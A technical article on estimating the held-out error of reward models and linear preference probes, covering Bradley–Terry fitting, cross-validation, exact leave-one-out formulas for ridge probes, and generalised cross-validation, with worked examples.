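# Estimating the held-out error of reward models and preference probes without a test set

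## Reward models, probes and the error to be estimated

A reward model is a function that scores replies. Developers fit it to records of which of two replies a person (or another language model) preferred, so that preferred replies score higher. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a language model to produce replies that score well. A preference probe is smaller, usually a linear function of the activations of a network whose weights stay frozen. Researchers fit such probes to predict which of two options a person, or the network itself, would choose.

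In both cases, the developer wants to know how often the fitted function will be wrong on comparisons it was not fitted to. The direct way is to collect a second set of labelled comparisons and count the mistakes, but labels cost money and many projects have only a few thousand. Statisticians have developed ways to estimate the same error from the training comparisons alone, using one or a few fits. These work well for linear models on fixed features and much less well when a whole deep network is trained.

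### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of two options and a record of which one the judge preferred. For language models the options are normally two replies to one prompt. The standard model of such data, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, assigns every option a positive strength and sets the probability that A wins to A's share of the two strengths added together. With each strength written as the exponential of a score r, this becomes

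P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the sigmoid. A one-point lead in score gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, as Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Now let the score be linear in fixed features, r(A) = wᵀφ(A), where φ(A) is a list of d numbers describing the reply (for instance a network's hidden state at the last token) and w is a list of d weights. Then

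r(A) − r(B) = wᵀφ(A) − wᵀφ(B) = wᵀ(φ(A) − φ(B)) = wᵀz.

The difference vector z is the features of option A minus those of option B. The model is then P(A preferred to B) = σ(wᵀz), which is logistic regression on z without an intercept. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces linear features to Springall in 1973 and the logistic-regression view to Bockenholt in 1988. The original model, with a free strength for each player, is a special case. *Ludometrics* (2018), a paper on measuring luck in games, writes it as a regression in which each row has a 1 for one player, a −1 for the opponent and zeros elsewhere. *What Do Llamas Really Think?* (2023) applies the idea to language models with a "Bradley-Terry probe" on the difference of two hidden states.

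The model has no intercept, although most regression software adds one by default. In a sports league an intercept represents home advantage, as *Selection of LLM Fine-Tuning Data based on Orthogonal Rules* (2024) explains; with replies it would represent a judge's bias toward the first reply. That makes sense only if z is always "first minus second". If z is "preferred minus rejected", every label equals one, and a fit with a free intercept can drive its loss to zero just by raising the intercept, without learning anything about the replies. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by adding a mirrored copy of each pair, −z with label 0. The copy has the same loss as the original, so it adds no information, and under a fixed penalty the doubling is equivalent to halving the penalty. Both copies must stay on the same side of any split, because otherwise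 the training half will contain mirrored copies of test pairs, along with their labels.

Subtraction also removes anything the two options share, including any feature of the prompt alone. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*. They show a model two texts, append either "1" or "2" as the answer to which is better, and subtract one activation vector from the other. This largely cancels the content of the texts and leaves a difference that includes the model's judgement and a constant offset, which arises because the tokens "1" and "2" differ. They remove the offset by centring the activations for each answer before subtracting, which is equivalent to using an intercept tied to the probe's weights.

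### Three cases

How much a developer can learn from a single fit depends on what the fit adjusts, and here three cases recur.

The first is the ridge probe, whose target is a number. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, offered the open-weight models Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and recorded which one the model chose. From these choices they estimated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, then fitted a linear probe that predicts a task's utility from the activations at the end of its prompt. Writing y for the target, ridge regression minimises

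½ Σ (yᵢ − wᵀzᵢ)² + (λ/2)‖w‖².

In the study by Gilg and colleagues, each row describes one task, so z holds that task's features and the probe has an intercept, which centring the data absorbs. The same formula covers graded preferences, where a judge records how strongly A beats B. In that case, y is the signed grade and z is the difference vector. The minimum has the closed form w = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹Zᵀy, where Z is the matrix with rows zᵢ.

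A logistic probe has only the record of who won. With z pointing from the rejected option to the preferred one, it minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(−wᵀzᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The objective has no closed-form solution, but it is strictly convex for positive λ, so any optimiser that converges reaches the same w. The probes of Maiya and colleagues are of this kind, apart from the centring. So is a linear reward head on a frozen language model. Such a head takes little compute to train, and *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) argues for storing the features once and doing reward-model research without GPUs. A head can also be nonlinear. The one in *OR Else* (2026) has a hidden layer and about a million parameters, fitted to 8,000 pairs on top of a frozen Llama-3.2-1B. Its features are still fixed, but its objective is no longer convex.

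In the third case the whole network is trained. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the score as a linear head applied to a hidden representation, as above, but they also train the network that produces the representation. The difference vectors therefore change at every training step, so there is no fixed Z to put in a formula. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to make a single pass over the data, to avoid overfitting. The choice of loss does not determine which case applies. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained some entire networks with the Bradley–Terry loss and others with squared error on graded attributes, and neither kind is a ridge probe.

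Papers scale λ differently. The formulas above sum the loss over all n rows. If a paper averages the loss instead and keeps the same penalty term, the λ in these formulas is n times the paper's λ.

### Log loss, accuracy and the optimism of training error

The margin of a pair is the score of the preferred option minus the score of the other, so it is negative when the model ranks the pair wrongly. Two measures of error use the margin. Log loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)). It equals log 2, about 0.693, when the scores are equal, falls to 0.05 at a margin of 3 and rises to 3.05 at a margin of −3, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Razin and colleagues count a tie as one half, so a model that scores every option the same gets 50% rather than zero. Doubling all the weights does not change accuracy but can change log loss a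 great deal, so the two measures may favour different values of λ.

The training error is the average of either measure over the training pairs, and the held-out error is its average over new pairs drawn from the same distribution. For a ridge probe, the natural counterpart to these measures is squared error.

Training error is too low because w was chosen to make it low and partly fits the noise in the training labels. In ordinary least squares with n = 5,000 rows, d = 1,000 features, a true linear relation and noise of variance s², the mean squared training error averages 0.8s². Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, give the classical correction, Mallows's Cp, which adds 2ds²/n, here 0.4s². The resulting 1.2s² is the error on fresh labels for the same feature vectors. The error is slightly higher on new feature vectors, and if the features are Gaussian, the paper's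 formula gives 1.25s², over 50% more than the training error.

The problem is often worse for preference probes, because a language model's hidden state has thousands of dimensions and the dataset may have no more pairs than that. If the number of pairs n is at most the dimension d and the difference vectors are linearly independent, some weight vector w gives every training pair a margin of 1. Scaling up w then drives the log loss to zero. This holds for any labels, even random ones, so 100% training accuracy in this case is no evidence that the probe will do well on held-out pairs.

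The penalty λ limits overfitting. A very large λ forces w towards zero, all probabilities towards one half and the log loss towards 0.693, while a very small one lets the model fit noise. The best value lies somewhere between. Training loss cannot be used to choose it, because that loss never falls as λ rises, so minimising it always favours the smallest penalty tried. Developers still sometimes report training figures. *OR Else* reports that its reward head ranked 60–61% of pairs correctly and states that this figure is in-sample. The head's accuracy on new pairs is unknown and probably lower.

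### Test splits, folds and the number of fits

The simplest remedy is to set aside a random part of the data, fit on the rest and compute the error on the part set aside. Choosing the penalty λ requires a third part, because the error will look lower on the pairs used to choose λ than on other pairs. Gilg and colleagues used 4,000 tasks to fit the probe, 1,000 to choose the penalty and 1,000 to test, and took the test utilities from an independent measurement run. Maiya and colleagues fitted on a random half of each dataset and tested on the other half, except in one experiment, where they trained on 5,000 examples and tested on the rest.

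Holding out a test set has two drawbacks when labels are scarce. The model learns from fewer pairs, a third fewer in the split that Gilg and colleagues used, and the estimate is still noisy. If the true accuracy is p, the standard error of the estimate on m independent test pairs is √(p(1 − p)/m). At 65% accuracy and 1,000 pairs, that is 1.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 62% to 68%, which is wide enough to hide most of the differences a developer cares about. Reducing the standard error to half a point takes about 9,100 test pairs. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) used nearly that many. Its linear probe, trained on 32,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public set of human judgements on chatbot replies, ranked 61.9% of 8,000 held-out pairs correctly, with an interval from 60.8% to 62.9%. A rule based only on differences in length and norm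 reached 52.9%, far below that interval. Smaller differences are harder to establish even with that many pairs. In one comparison, a probe trained on pairs beat a probe trained on single replies by 1.3 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 2.3.

K-fold cross-validation avoids giving up any labels for good. The procedure is:

1. Divide the n pairs at random into K equal parts, called folds.
2. Leave out one fold, fit the model to the other K − 1, and record the loss on each pair left out.
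3. Repeat until every fold has been left out once, and average the n recorded losses.

Every pair is used for testing once and for training K − 1 times. Each tested model is trained on slightly less data than the final one (4,500 pairs instead of 5,000 when K is 10). Accuracy generally improves with data, so the estimated error is somewhat too high on average, as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out. Leave-one-out cross-validation sets K = n, which nearly eliminates this bias.

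Cross-validation multiplies the number of fits. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), which fits ridge probes to predict places and dates, searches 20 values of the penalty, a typical grid. With a grid that size, ten-fold cross-validation needs 200 fits, and leave-one-out on 5,000 pairs needs 100,000. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained 540 configurations of a linear head on stored features from a two-billion-parameter model in about nine GPU-minutes, or one second each. At that rate, 200 fits take under four minutes and 100,000 take 28 hours, which is slow but feasible. The same paper reports that training the head takes about a thousandth of the compute of fine-tuning the whole backbone, excluding the forward passes that both need. If that ratio holds for the two-billion-parameter model, 200 full fine-tunes would take more than 50 GPU-hours and 100,000 would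 take over three GPU-years. The Bradley–Terry half of the study by Ahrabian and colleagues already needed some 400 runs to search ten learning rates for each of 40 base models with a single validation set. Ridge probes don't need the 5,000 refits for each penalty value, because exact leave-one-out errors can be computed from one fit.

Cross-validation estimates are also less certain than the usual standard error, the standard deviation of the n losses divided by √n, would imply. That formula assumes the losses are independent, but they are correlated because each pair also helps train the models tested on the other folds. Bates and colleagues simulated a sparse logistic regression with 90 observations and 1,000 features, where intervals computed this way missed the true error 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%. The intervals had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss at the intended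 rate. The example is deliberately hard, with far more features than observations, but probes on small preference datasets are often in the same position.

### Whose error, and on which replies

"The error of the model" can mean several things. A developer about to deploy a particular w wants the error of that w on new pairs. The average error of the fitting procedure over all possible training sets of size n is more useful to someone choosing between penalties or between layers to probe.

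Cross-validation estimates the average error over training sets, even though it uses the same data that produced w. Bates and colleagues prove, for ordinary least squares with Gaussian noise of constant variance, that the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's error, given the feature vectors. If someone relabelled the same feature vectors with fresh noise and cross-validated on those labels, the estimate would be just as informative about the original model's error. Their proof extends to Mallows's Cp, and to a test split when the developer then refits on all the data. A developer who instead deploys the model fitted to the training part does get a direct estimate of its error. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) also treats cross-validation as an evaluation of the training procedure.

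The theorem does not cover ridge or logistic probes. When the number of features d is fixed and the number of pairs n grows, the difference between one fitted model's error and the average error over training sets becomes small relative to the noise in the estimate. The difference persists when d grows in proportion to n, which is closer to the situation of most probes. It does not harm the choice of λ, which requires only the average error. A developer who quotes the estimate as the accuracy of one deployed reward model should allow for extra uncertainty around it.

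A third target is the error on replies that another policy, meaning the language model that generates replies, will produce later. Reward models exist largely to score such replies, and as a policy is trained against the reward, its replies become less like those in the original pairs. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested them on its own test set, on paraphrased and translated versions of its replies, and on mathematics and code. Models with a linear head usually beat models that derive the reward from the language model's own token probabilities, both on the original test set and on the reworded replies. On mathematics and code, the models based on token probabilities did as well or better, so a developer who chose a model by its results on held-out UltraFeedback pairs could have chosen the wrong one for code.

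Random folds cannot detect this, because each fold resembles the others. Holding out a whole category can detect part of it. When Gilg and colleagues held out one topic at a time, the correlation between predicted and measured utilities fell from 0.867 to 0.834 on Gemma and from 0.943 to 0.872 on Qwen.

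## Exact leave-one-out error for a ridge probe from one fit

In a ridge probe, dividing a pair's ordinary residual by one minus the pair's leverage gives exactly the residual that the pair would have if the developer removed it and refitted the probe. In *cv*, a paper on an R package for cross-validation, Fox and Monette (2026) predicted the fuel economy of 392 cars from a quadratic in horsepower, using ordinary least squares (λ = 0). The division gave the same mean squared error as 392 separate refits, 19.248, and was about 100 times faster. The training error was 18.985. Leave-one-out also involves no random split, so two people with the same data get the same estimate.

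### Deriving the identity

Write A for ZᵀZ + λI, so that w = A⁻¹Zᵀy. The fitted values are then

ŷ = Zw = ZA⁻¹Zᵀy = Hy, where H = ZA⁻¹Zᵀ.

The n × n matrix H depends on the features and the penalty but not on the labels. Its diagonal entry hᵢ = zᵢᵀA⁻¹zᵢ is the leverage of row i. If yᵢ rises by one unit and the other labels stay fixed, the fitted value for row i rises by hᵢ. When λ is positive, leverage is at least 0 and below 1. It is high when zᵢ is long or points in a direction that few other rows cover, because the other rows then provide little information for fitting row i.

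The brute-force route would factorise a new matrix for every row left out, and as *CV Ridge (LOO)* (2019) explains, those factorisations repeat nearly all of each other's work. The change from one to the next is small enough to write down:

1. Leaving out row i turns A into A − zᵢzᵢᵀ, and Zᵀy into Zᵀy − yᵢzᵢ. The matrix zᵢzᵢᵀ has rank one.
2. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change. Here it yields (A − zᵢzᵢᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + A⁻¹zᵢzᵢᵀA⁻¹/(1 − hᵢ).
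3. Multiplying this inverse by Zᵀy − yᵢzᵢ gives the new weights, w₋ᵢ = w − yᵢA⁻¹zᵢ + A⁻¹zᵢ(ŷᵢ − hᵢyᵢ)/(1 − hᵢ). With eᵢ = yᵢ − ŷᵢ for the ordinary residual, the last two terms combine and w₋ᵢ = w − A⁻¹zᵢeᵢ/(1 − hᵢ).
4. The prediction for the missing row is therefore zᵢᵀw₋ᵢ = ŷᵢ − hᵢeᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), and subtracting it from yᵢ leaves

yᵢ − zᵢᵀw₋ᵢ = eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ).

Rifkin and Lippert, in *Notes on Regularized Least Squares* (2007), reach the same result with less algebra. Let p be the left-out prediction for row i. Putting row i back with the label p would leave the weights unchanged, because they already fit that label with zero loss. So changing the label from yᵢ to p moves the fitted value from ŷᵢ to p. Fitted values are linear in the labels, so this move must also equal hᵢ(p − yᵢ). Setting p − ŷᵢ equal to hᵢ(p − yᵢ) and solving for p gives the identity again. The linearity is special to squared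 loss and does not hold for the Bradley–Terry loss.

They also offer a third way to see it, which is to add an unpenalised feature that equals one for row i and zero for every other row. This feature lets the fit match yᵢ exactly, so row i no longer affects w, and its coefficient is the left-out residual.

The derivation keeps λ fixed when a row is removed, which is natural when the loss is a sum. If the loss is an average with a fixed penalty, removing a row also changes the equivalent λ from n to n − 1 times that penalty, a difference of order 1/n.

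Statisticians call the sum of the squared left-out residuals PRESS, for "prediction sum of squares". D. M. Allen proposed it in a 1971 technical report at the University of Kentucky for choosing which variables to put in a regression. Golub, Heath and Wahba (1979), in *Generalized Cross-Validation as a Method for Choosing a Good Ridge Parameter*, used it to choose the ridge penalty and gave the ridge version of the formula, dividing each residual by one minus its leverage. They divide the sum by n and write the penalty as nλ, so their λ has to be multiplied by n to match the one above.

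### Three pairs worked by hand

As an example, we fit a single-feature probe with λ = 1 to three pairs that have feature differences z = 1, 2, 3 and graded preferences y = 1, 1, 3. Then ZᵀZ = 14, A = 15 and Zᵀy = 1 + 2 + 9 = 12, so w = 12/15 = 0.8. Each leverage is z²/15.

| z | y | Fitted value | Residual | Leverage | Left-out residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1/15 | 0.214 |
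| 2 | 1 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 4/15 | −0.818 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 9/15 | 1.5 |

We can check the last row by dropping the third pair and refitting. This gives ZᵀZ + λ = 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 and Zᵀy = 1 + 2 = 3, so w = 0.5. The prediction at z = 3 is 1.5, so the residual is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, which matches the formula's result.

The mean squared error is 0.253 in training and 0.988 under leave-one-out, nearly four times as much. Most of the increase comes from the third pair. Its training residual is no larger than the second pair's, but only because its own label pulled the fit towards it. The pair's leverage is 0.6, which means that its label has a weight of 0.6 in its own fitted value.

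### More features than pairs

The matrix A has d rows and columns, which is inconvenient when a hidden state has 4,096 dimensions and the developer has 2,000 pairs. An equivalent form uses the n × n matrix G = ZZᵀ, whose entries are the inner products between difference vectors. Because H = G(G + λI)⁻¹ = I − λ(G + λI)⁻¹, the vector of residuals is λ(G + λI)⁻¹y, and one minus the leverage of row i is λ times diagonal entry i of (G + λI)⁻¹. The factor λ cancels in the division, leaving

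left-out residual i = [(G + λI)⁻¹y]ᵢ / [(G + λI)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.

Rifkin and Lippert derive this for any kernel, meaning any function that serves as the inner product, so it also covers some nonlinear probes.

The cancellation helps when the difference vectors are linearly independent, so that the probe can fit any labels. In that case, as λ approaches zero, all training residuals go to zero and all leverages go to one, so the first formula becomes zero divided by zero while the second stays finite. For two pairs with z₁ = (1, 0), z₂ = (1, 1) and both labels equal to 1, the unpenalised probe has no training error, but the left-out residuals are 0.5 and 0. A developer can therefore estimate the held-out error even when the probe fits the training labels perfectly.

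Golub and colleagues found that PRESS can't choose a penalty when each row has only one nonzero feature and no two rows share it. H is then diagonal and the left-out residual equals yᵢ whatever the penalty, so PRESS is constant. The same happens whenever the difference vectors are orthogonal to one another, and high-dimensional activations can come fairly close to that. They took this as a reason to average the leverages, which gives generalised cross-validation. But they wanted to estimate the error on fresh labels for the same feature vectors, which does depend on the penalty. For a new pair orthogonal to all the training pairs, the probe predicts zero at every penalty, so a flat PRESS curve is correct.

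### One factorisation for a grid of penalties

Changing λ changes (G + λI)⁻¹, but not the eigenvectors of G. Write G = QΛQᵀ, where the columns of Q are the eigenvectors and Λ holds the eigenvalues Λ₁, …, Λₙ on its diagonal. Then

(G + λI)⁻¹ = Q(Λ + λI)⁻¹Qᵀ,

and its diagonal entry i is the sum over k of Qᵢₖ²/(Λₖ + λ). After one eigendecomposition, each further penalty needs only a few multiplications by matrices that are already in memory.

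For n = 2,000 pairs with d = 4,096 features, forming G takes roughly n²d operations, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁰, leaving out constant factors here and below. The eigendecomposition takes n³, or 8 × 10⁹; Rifkin and Lippert estimate that it takes perhaps four times as much computation as solving a single linear system of that size. Each penalty then takes n² operations for the numerators and n² for the diagonal. For a grid of 20 penalties that comes to 1.6 × 10⁸, under 1% of the total, which is what Rifkin and Lippert mean when they write that the search over λ comes "at essentially no additional cost". Inverting G + λI afresh for each penalty, a comparison made in lecture slides from MIT, would take 20n³, or 1.6 × 10¹¹. Removing each pair and refitting at each penalty would take 40,000 fits and some 3 × 10¹⁴ operations.

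When there are more pairs than features, using the singular value decomposition Z = USVᵀ requires less computation. It takes about nd² operations once and nd for each penalty, and the leverage of row i is the sum over k of Uᵢₖ²Sₖ²/(Sₖ² + λ). The corresponding entry-by-entry formula in *Notes on Regularized Least Squares* omits the square on the singular values, although the matrix formula above it includes the square.

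H does not depend on the labels, so one factorisation also works for several sets of labels on the same pairs, such as separate grades for helpfulness and accuracy. Memory is the usual limit on the n × n form. In double precision, G takes up 200 megabytes for 5,000 pairs and 20 gigabytes for 50,000. Developers with very large datasets often use iterative solvers such as conjugate gradient, which find w without a factorisation and so don't provide the leverages. With that much data, they can set aside a separate validation set with little loss to training.

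### Pairwise accuracy, and squared error on ±1 labels

The left-out prediction for row i is yᵢ − eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). The estimate of pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs whose left-out prediction has the same sign as y, counting a prediction of exactly zero as half correct. In the three-pair example, the left-out predictions are 0.786, 1.818 and 1.5. All are positive, like the labels, so the left-out accuracy is 100% despite the large squared error.

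Most preference data record only the winner. A developer can still fit a ridge probe, by setting y to 1 where the first option won and −1 where the second did. The margin on the training pair is then mᵢ = yᵢŷᵢ, and the identity becomes

left-out margin = (mᵢ − hᵢ)/(1 − hᵢ).

The probe ranks a left-out pair correctly if and only if the pair's training margin exceeds its leverage. For example, if a pair has a training margin of 0.3 and a leverage of 0.4, the probe ranks it correctly in training but incorrectly when it is left out, because its margin falls to −0.17.

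When each row is a single item instead of a pair, as in the utility probes of Gilg and colleagues, comparing two items fairly requires a fit that excludes both. Leaving out two rows at once requires a block version of the formula. A pair stored with its mirrored copy also needs the block version, because both rows must be left out together.

The function of z that minimises squared error on ±1 labels is 2P − 1, where P is the probability that the first option wins given z. If we read (1 + ŷ)/2 as a predicted probability, the squared error is four times the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. A probe that always predicts zero has a squared error of 1.0, and even the lowest achievable error is usually high. If the judge chose the better reply 65% of the time in every pair, the best possible predictor would rank 65% of pairs correctly and still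 have a squared error of 4 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.91. A left-out error of 0.93 may therefore come from a decent probe.

The leave-one-out squared error approximates the Bradley–Terry log loss only when all margins are small. Squared error penalizes margins above the target of 1, so margins of 3 and −1 both have a squared error of 4, whereas their log losses are 0.05 and 1.31. The ridge scores also differ from Bradley–Terry scores. If the true score difference is t, the ridge margin estimates 2σ(t) − 1, which is close to t/2 near zero (0.46 at t = 1) but levels off (0.91 at t = 3, where t/2 would be 1.5). Squared error can still produce a good ranking, but a developer who needs calibrated preference probabilities, or who wants to choose λ by log loss, should fit the logistic probe and use its approximate leave-one-out formula.

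### Centring and scaling

The identity assumes that removing a row leaves the other rows' features and labels unchanged. This assumption fails if the developer first subtracts means computed on all n rows, because removing a row changes those means and therefore the other rows' centered values.

The three pairs show how much this can matter when n is tiny. Centring z and y and refitting with λ = 1 gives a slope of 2/3. The third row has a residual of 2/3 and a leverage of 1/3, so the formula gives a left-out residual of 1. But refitting with an intercept on the first two rows, both labelled 1, predicts 1 for the third, so the true left-out residual is 2. Adding 1/n to every leverage corrects this exactly, because centring is equivalent to fitting an unpenalised intercept. The third row's leverage becomes 1/3 + 1/3, and the formula gives 2.

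Scaling has no such remedy, because it changes the penalty. Dividing a feature by its root mean square r and applying a penalty of 1 is equivalent to applying a penalty of r² to the original feature. In the example, r² is 14/3 when computed from all three rows but 2.5 when computed from the first two. With no intercept, applying the formula after scaling gives a left-out residual of 2.07 for the third row, while recomputing the scale and refitting on the first two rows gives 1.8.

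With thousands of pairs, one row barely changes a mean or a standard deviation, so the discrepancy is normally negligible. It can still matter for features that are almost zero in all but a few rows. Preprocessing that uses the labels is a more serious problem. If the developer keeps only the hidden dimensions that correlate with y, every label has influenced the features, and a valid error estimate requires repeating the selection within each fold.

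### What RidgeCV computes

Scikit-learn's *RidgeCV* class uses the identity to choose the penalty when fitting ridge regression. Its parameter alpha equals λ when the loss is half the summed squared error. By default, it computes exact leave-one-out errors at alpha = 0.1, 1 and 10 and keeps the value with the lowest mean squared error. If you pass a number of folds, it refits the model for each fold instead.

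The default grid has only three penalties, which is too coarse for most purposes. The class also fits an intercept by default, so if every preference pair is labelled 1, the leave-one-out error is zero at every penalty. Even with varied grades, the intercept can change which penalty is chosen. On the three pairs above, the left-out mean squared errors over the default grid are 0.837, 0.988 and 2.011 without an intercept, so the error is lowest at a penalty of 0.1. With an intercept they are 2.417, 1.667 and 1.912, and the lowest is at a penalty of 1.

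Scikit-learn's `store_cv_results` option keeps the leave-one-out value for each row and penalty. By default, these values are squared errors, which don't reveal the sign of the prediction. Pairwise accuracy depends on that sign, so to compute it the user has to set a scorer, which makes scikit-learn store predictions instead.

The name of another option, gcv_mode, reflects an old confusion. An early scikit-learn user guide called the method "Generalized Cross-Validation" and described it as an efficient form of leave-one-out. The class uses each row's own leverage, so it reports leave-one-out error, not GCV as Golub and colleagues defined it. The June release made these errors numerically stable at small alpha, according to scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* release notes (2026). Anyone who searched very small penalties with an earlier version has some reason to rerun the search.

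*World Properties without World Models* is a recent example of RidgeCV in use, though not on preferences. It tests whether fixed word vectors, which involve no language model, can predict where a place is or when a person died as well as a transformer's activations can. The datasets cover 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. RidgeCV fitted each probe with an intercept and used the training rows to choose its penalty λ from 29 values between 10⁻² and 10⁵. Refitting for each omitted training place at each penalty would have taken around 900,000 fits per representation. On a separate test split of about 7,000 entries per dataset, the word vectors reached an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. The datasets were large enough to allow this split, and the leave-one-out errors were used only to choose λ.

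## Generalised cross-validation and its accuracy on neural network features

Generalised cross-validation (GCV) divides every residual by one minus the average leverage, where leave-one-out uses each pair's own leverage. All pairs then share one divisor, so GCV is the training error divided by a constant:

GCV = [(1/n) Σ eᵢ²] / (1 − h̄)², where h̄ = (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n.

The sum of the leverages is the fit's effective degrees of freedom, df, so the mean leverage h̄ is df/n. Without a penalty, df equals the number of features, d, if the features are linearly independent and there are more pairs than features. With a penalty, df = Σ Λₖ/(Λₖ + λ), where the Λₖ are the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ. A direction in which the difference vectors vary a lot counts as almost one degree of freedom, and a direction whose eigenvalue equals λ counts as half.

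### Why average the leverages

Craven and Wahba proposed GCV in 1978 for fitting smooth curves to noisy data, and Golub and colleagues applied it to ridge regression a year later. According to *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022), they wanted a result that did not depend on how the data are rotated.

Multiplying Z and y on the left by an orthogonal n × n matrix Q rotates the data, making each new row a mixture of the old rows. This leaves the sum of squared residuals unchanged for every w, so the ridge weights don't change either. The leave-one-out error changes, because removing a mixture of rows is different from removing one row. GCV doesn't change, because it depends only on the total squared residual and the sum of the leverages, which are the same after rotation. Some choice of Q always makes all n leverages equal, and GCV is the exact leave-one-out error on data rotated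 by that Q.

A preference probe may not need this property, because the developer wants to know the error on new pairs, and a mixture of pairs is not a real comparison.

On the three pairs worked by hand earlier, the average leverage is 0.311 and GCV gives 0.253/(1 − 0.311)² = 0.534, while the leave-one-out error is 0.988. The two estimates differ because the leverages are very uneven. Leave-one-out multiplies the three squared residuals by 1.15, 1.86 and 6.25, whereas GCV multiplies all of them by 2.11. The third pair has a leverage of 0.6 and one of the two largest residuals, so averaging its leverage with two much smaller ones removes most of its correction.

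GCV can also be higher than the leave-one-out error. For a probe that fits every label, both tend to finite limits as λ approaches zero. *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (Shinkyu, 2026) gives the GCV limit, which in the notation used here is (1/n)‖G⁻¹y‖² divided by the square of (1/n) tr G⁻¹, with G = ZZᵀ. For the two pairs (1, 0) and (1, 1) from the previous section, both labelled 1, GCV tends to 0.222 and the leave-one-out error to 0.125. With thousands of difference vectors of similar length, the leverages usually lie close to their average, so the two estimates nearly agree.

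Leave-one-out is a better default than GCV for any probe small enough to factorise. After the eigendecomposition, GCV takes only about n operations per penalty, but leave-one-out is so fast that the difference hardly matters. Leave-one-out also provides a margin for each pair, which the developer needs to calculate pairwise accuracy, while GCV provides only a squared error.

GCV is more useful when n and d are both too large for a factorisation. An iterative solver can still find the residuals, and a few extra fits can estimate df. Each extra fit trains the ridge probe with a vector u of n random signs as its labels. The inner product of u with the fitted values has expected value exactly df.

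### Why GCV can be right when features outnumber pairs

It is not obvious that a rescaled training error should work when d exceeds n. Write Σ̂ = ZᵀZ/n for the second-moment matrix of the training pairs and Σ for the average of zzᵀ over all possible pairs. When d exceeds n, Σ̂ has at least d − n eigenvalues equal to zero, so it can be a very poor approximation to Σ. Random matrix theory offers a different approximation, which adjusts the penalty as well as the matrix. Wei and colleagues average the loss, so their penalty is μ = λ/n in the notation used here. The Marchenko–Pastur approximation is

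μ(Σ̂ + μI)⁻¹ ≈ κ(Σ + κI)⁻¹,

where κ is the positive solution of

1 = μ/κ + (1/n) Σⱼ γⱼ/(κ + γⱼ),

and the γⱼ are the eigenvalues of Σ. The number κ is the effective regularisation. A probe fitted to n pairs with penalty μ shrinks the true weights about as much as a probe fitted to unlimited pairs with the larger penalty κ.

Suppose there are twice as many features as pairs, every γⱼ is 1, and the penalty is almost zero. The equation becomes 1 = 2/(κ + 1), so κ = 1. Even though the penalty is almost zero, the fitted weights are on average half the true ones, as they would be with unlimited data and a penalty of 1.

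The approximation also implies that 1 − h̄ ≈ μ/κ, so GCV multiplies the training error by about (κ/μ)². Wei and colleagues use this in a heuristic proof that GCV approaches the true error. They first consider labels that are exactly linear, y = βᵀz.

1. The training error is then μ²βᵀ(Σ̂ + μI)⁻¹Σ̂(Σ̂ + μI)⁻¹β.
2. Dividing by (1 − h̄)² ≈ μ²/κ² cancels μ² and leaves κ² times βᵀ(Σ̂ + μI)⁻¹Σ̂(Σ̂ + μI)⁻¹β.
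3. That last expression is the derivative of μβᵀ(Σ̂ + μI)⁻¹β with respect to μ. By the Marchenko–Pastur approximation, the quantity being differentiated is close to κβᵀ(Σ + κI)⁻¹β.
4. Differentiating the new form gives GCV ≈ κ²κ′ Σⱼ γⱼ(βᵀvⱼ)²/(κ + γⱼ)², where κ′ is the derivative of κ with respect to μ and vⱼ is the eigenvector of Σ that belongs to γⱼ.

Other researchers had already derived the final expression as an approximation to the squared error on new data. The expression depends on Σ and β, which are unknown in practice, but GCV approximates it from the training data alone.

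In the example with twice as many features as pairs, κ′ is 2 and the expression equals ‖β‖²/2. We can check this directly. With no penalty, the probe recovers the part of β that lies in the span of the n training vectors. That span is a random subspace with half of the 2n dimensions, so on average the probe misses half of the squared length of β. The limit of GCV is therefore correct even though the training error is zero.

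Preference labels are noisy. Wei and colleagues include label noise in their proof by treating it as one more feature, with a tiny variance and a huge weight. Noise of variance s² adds κ′s² to the error, or 2s² in the example. One s² comes from the noise in the new label and the other from the training noise that the probe has fitted.

Their rigorous version bounds the gap between GCV and the true error by roughly 1/(μ√n), after scaling the labels and features to average squared lengths of at most one. The guarantee is therefore weak at very small penalties, and it depends on the Marchenko–Pastur approximation, which Knowles and Yin established in 2017 for features that are linear combinations of independent variables. Σ is unknown for real features, so Wei and colleagues could not check the approximation directly. They checked that its two parts made consistent predictions about quantities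 they could measure.

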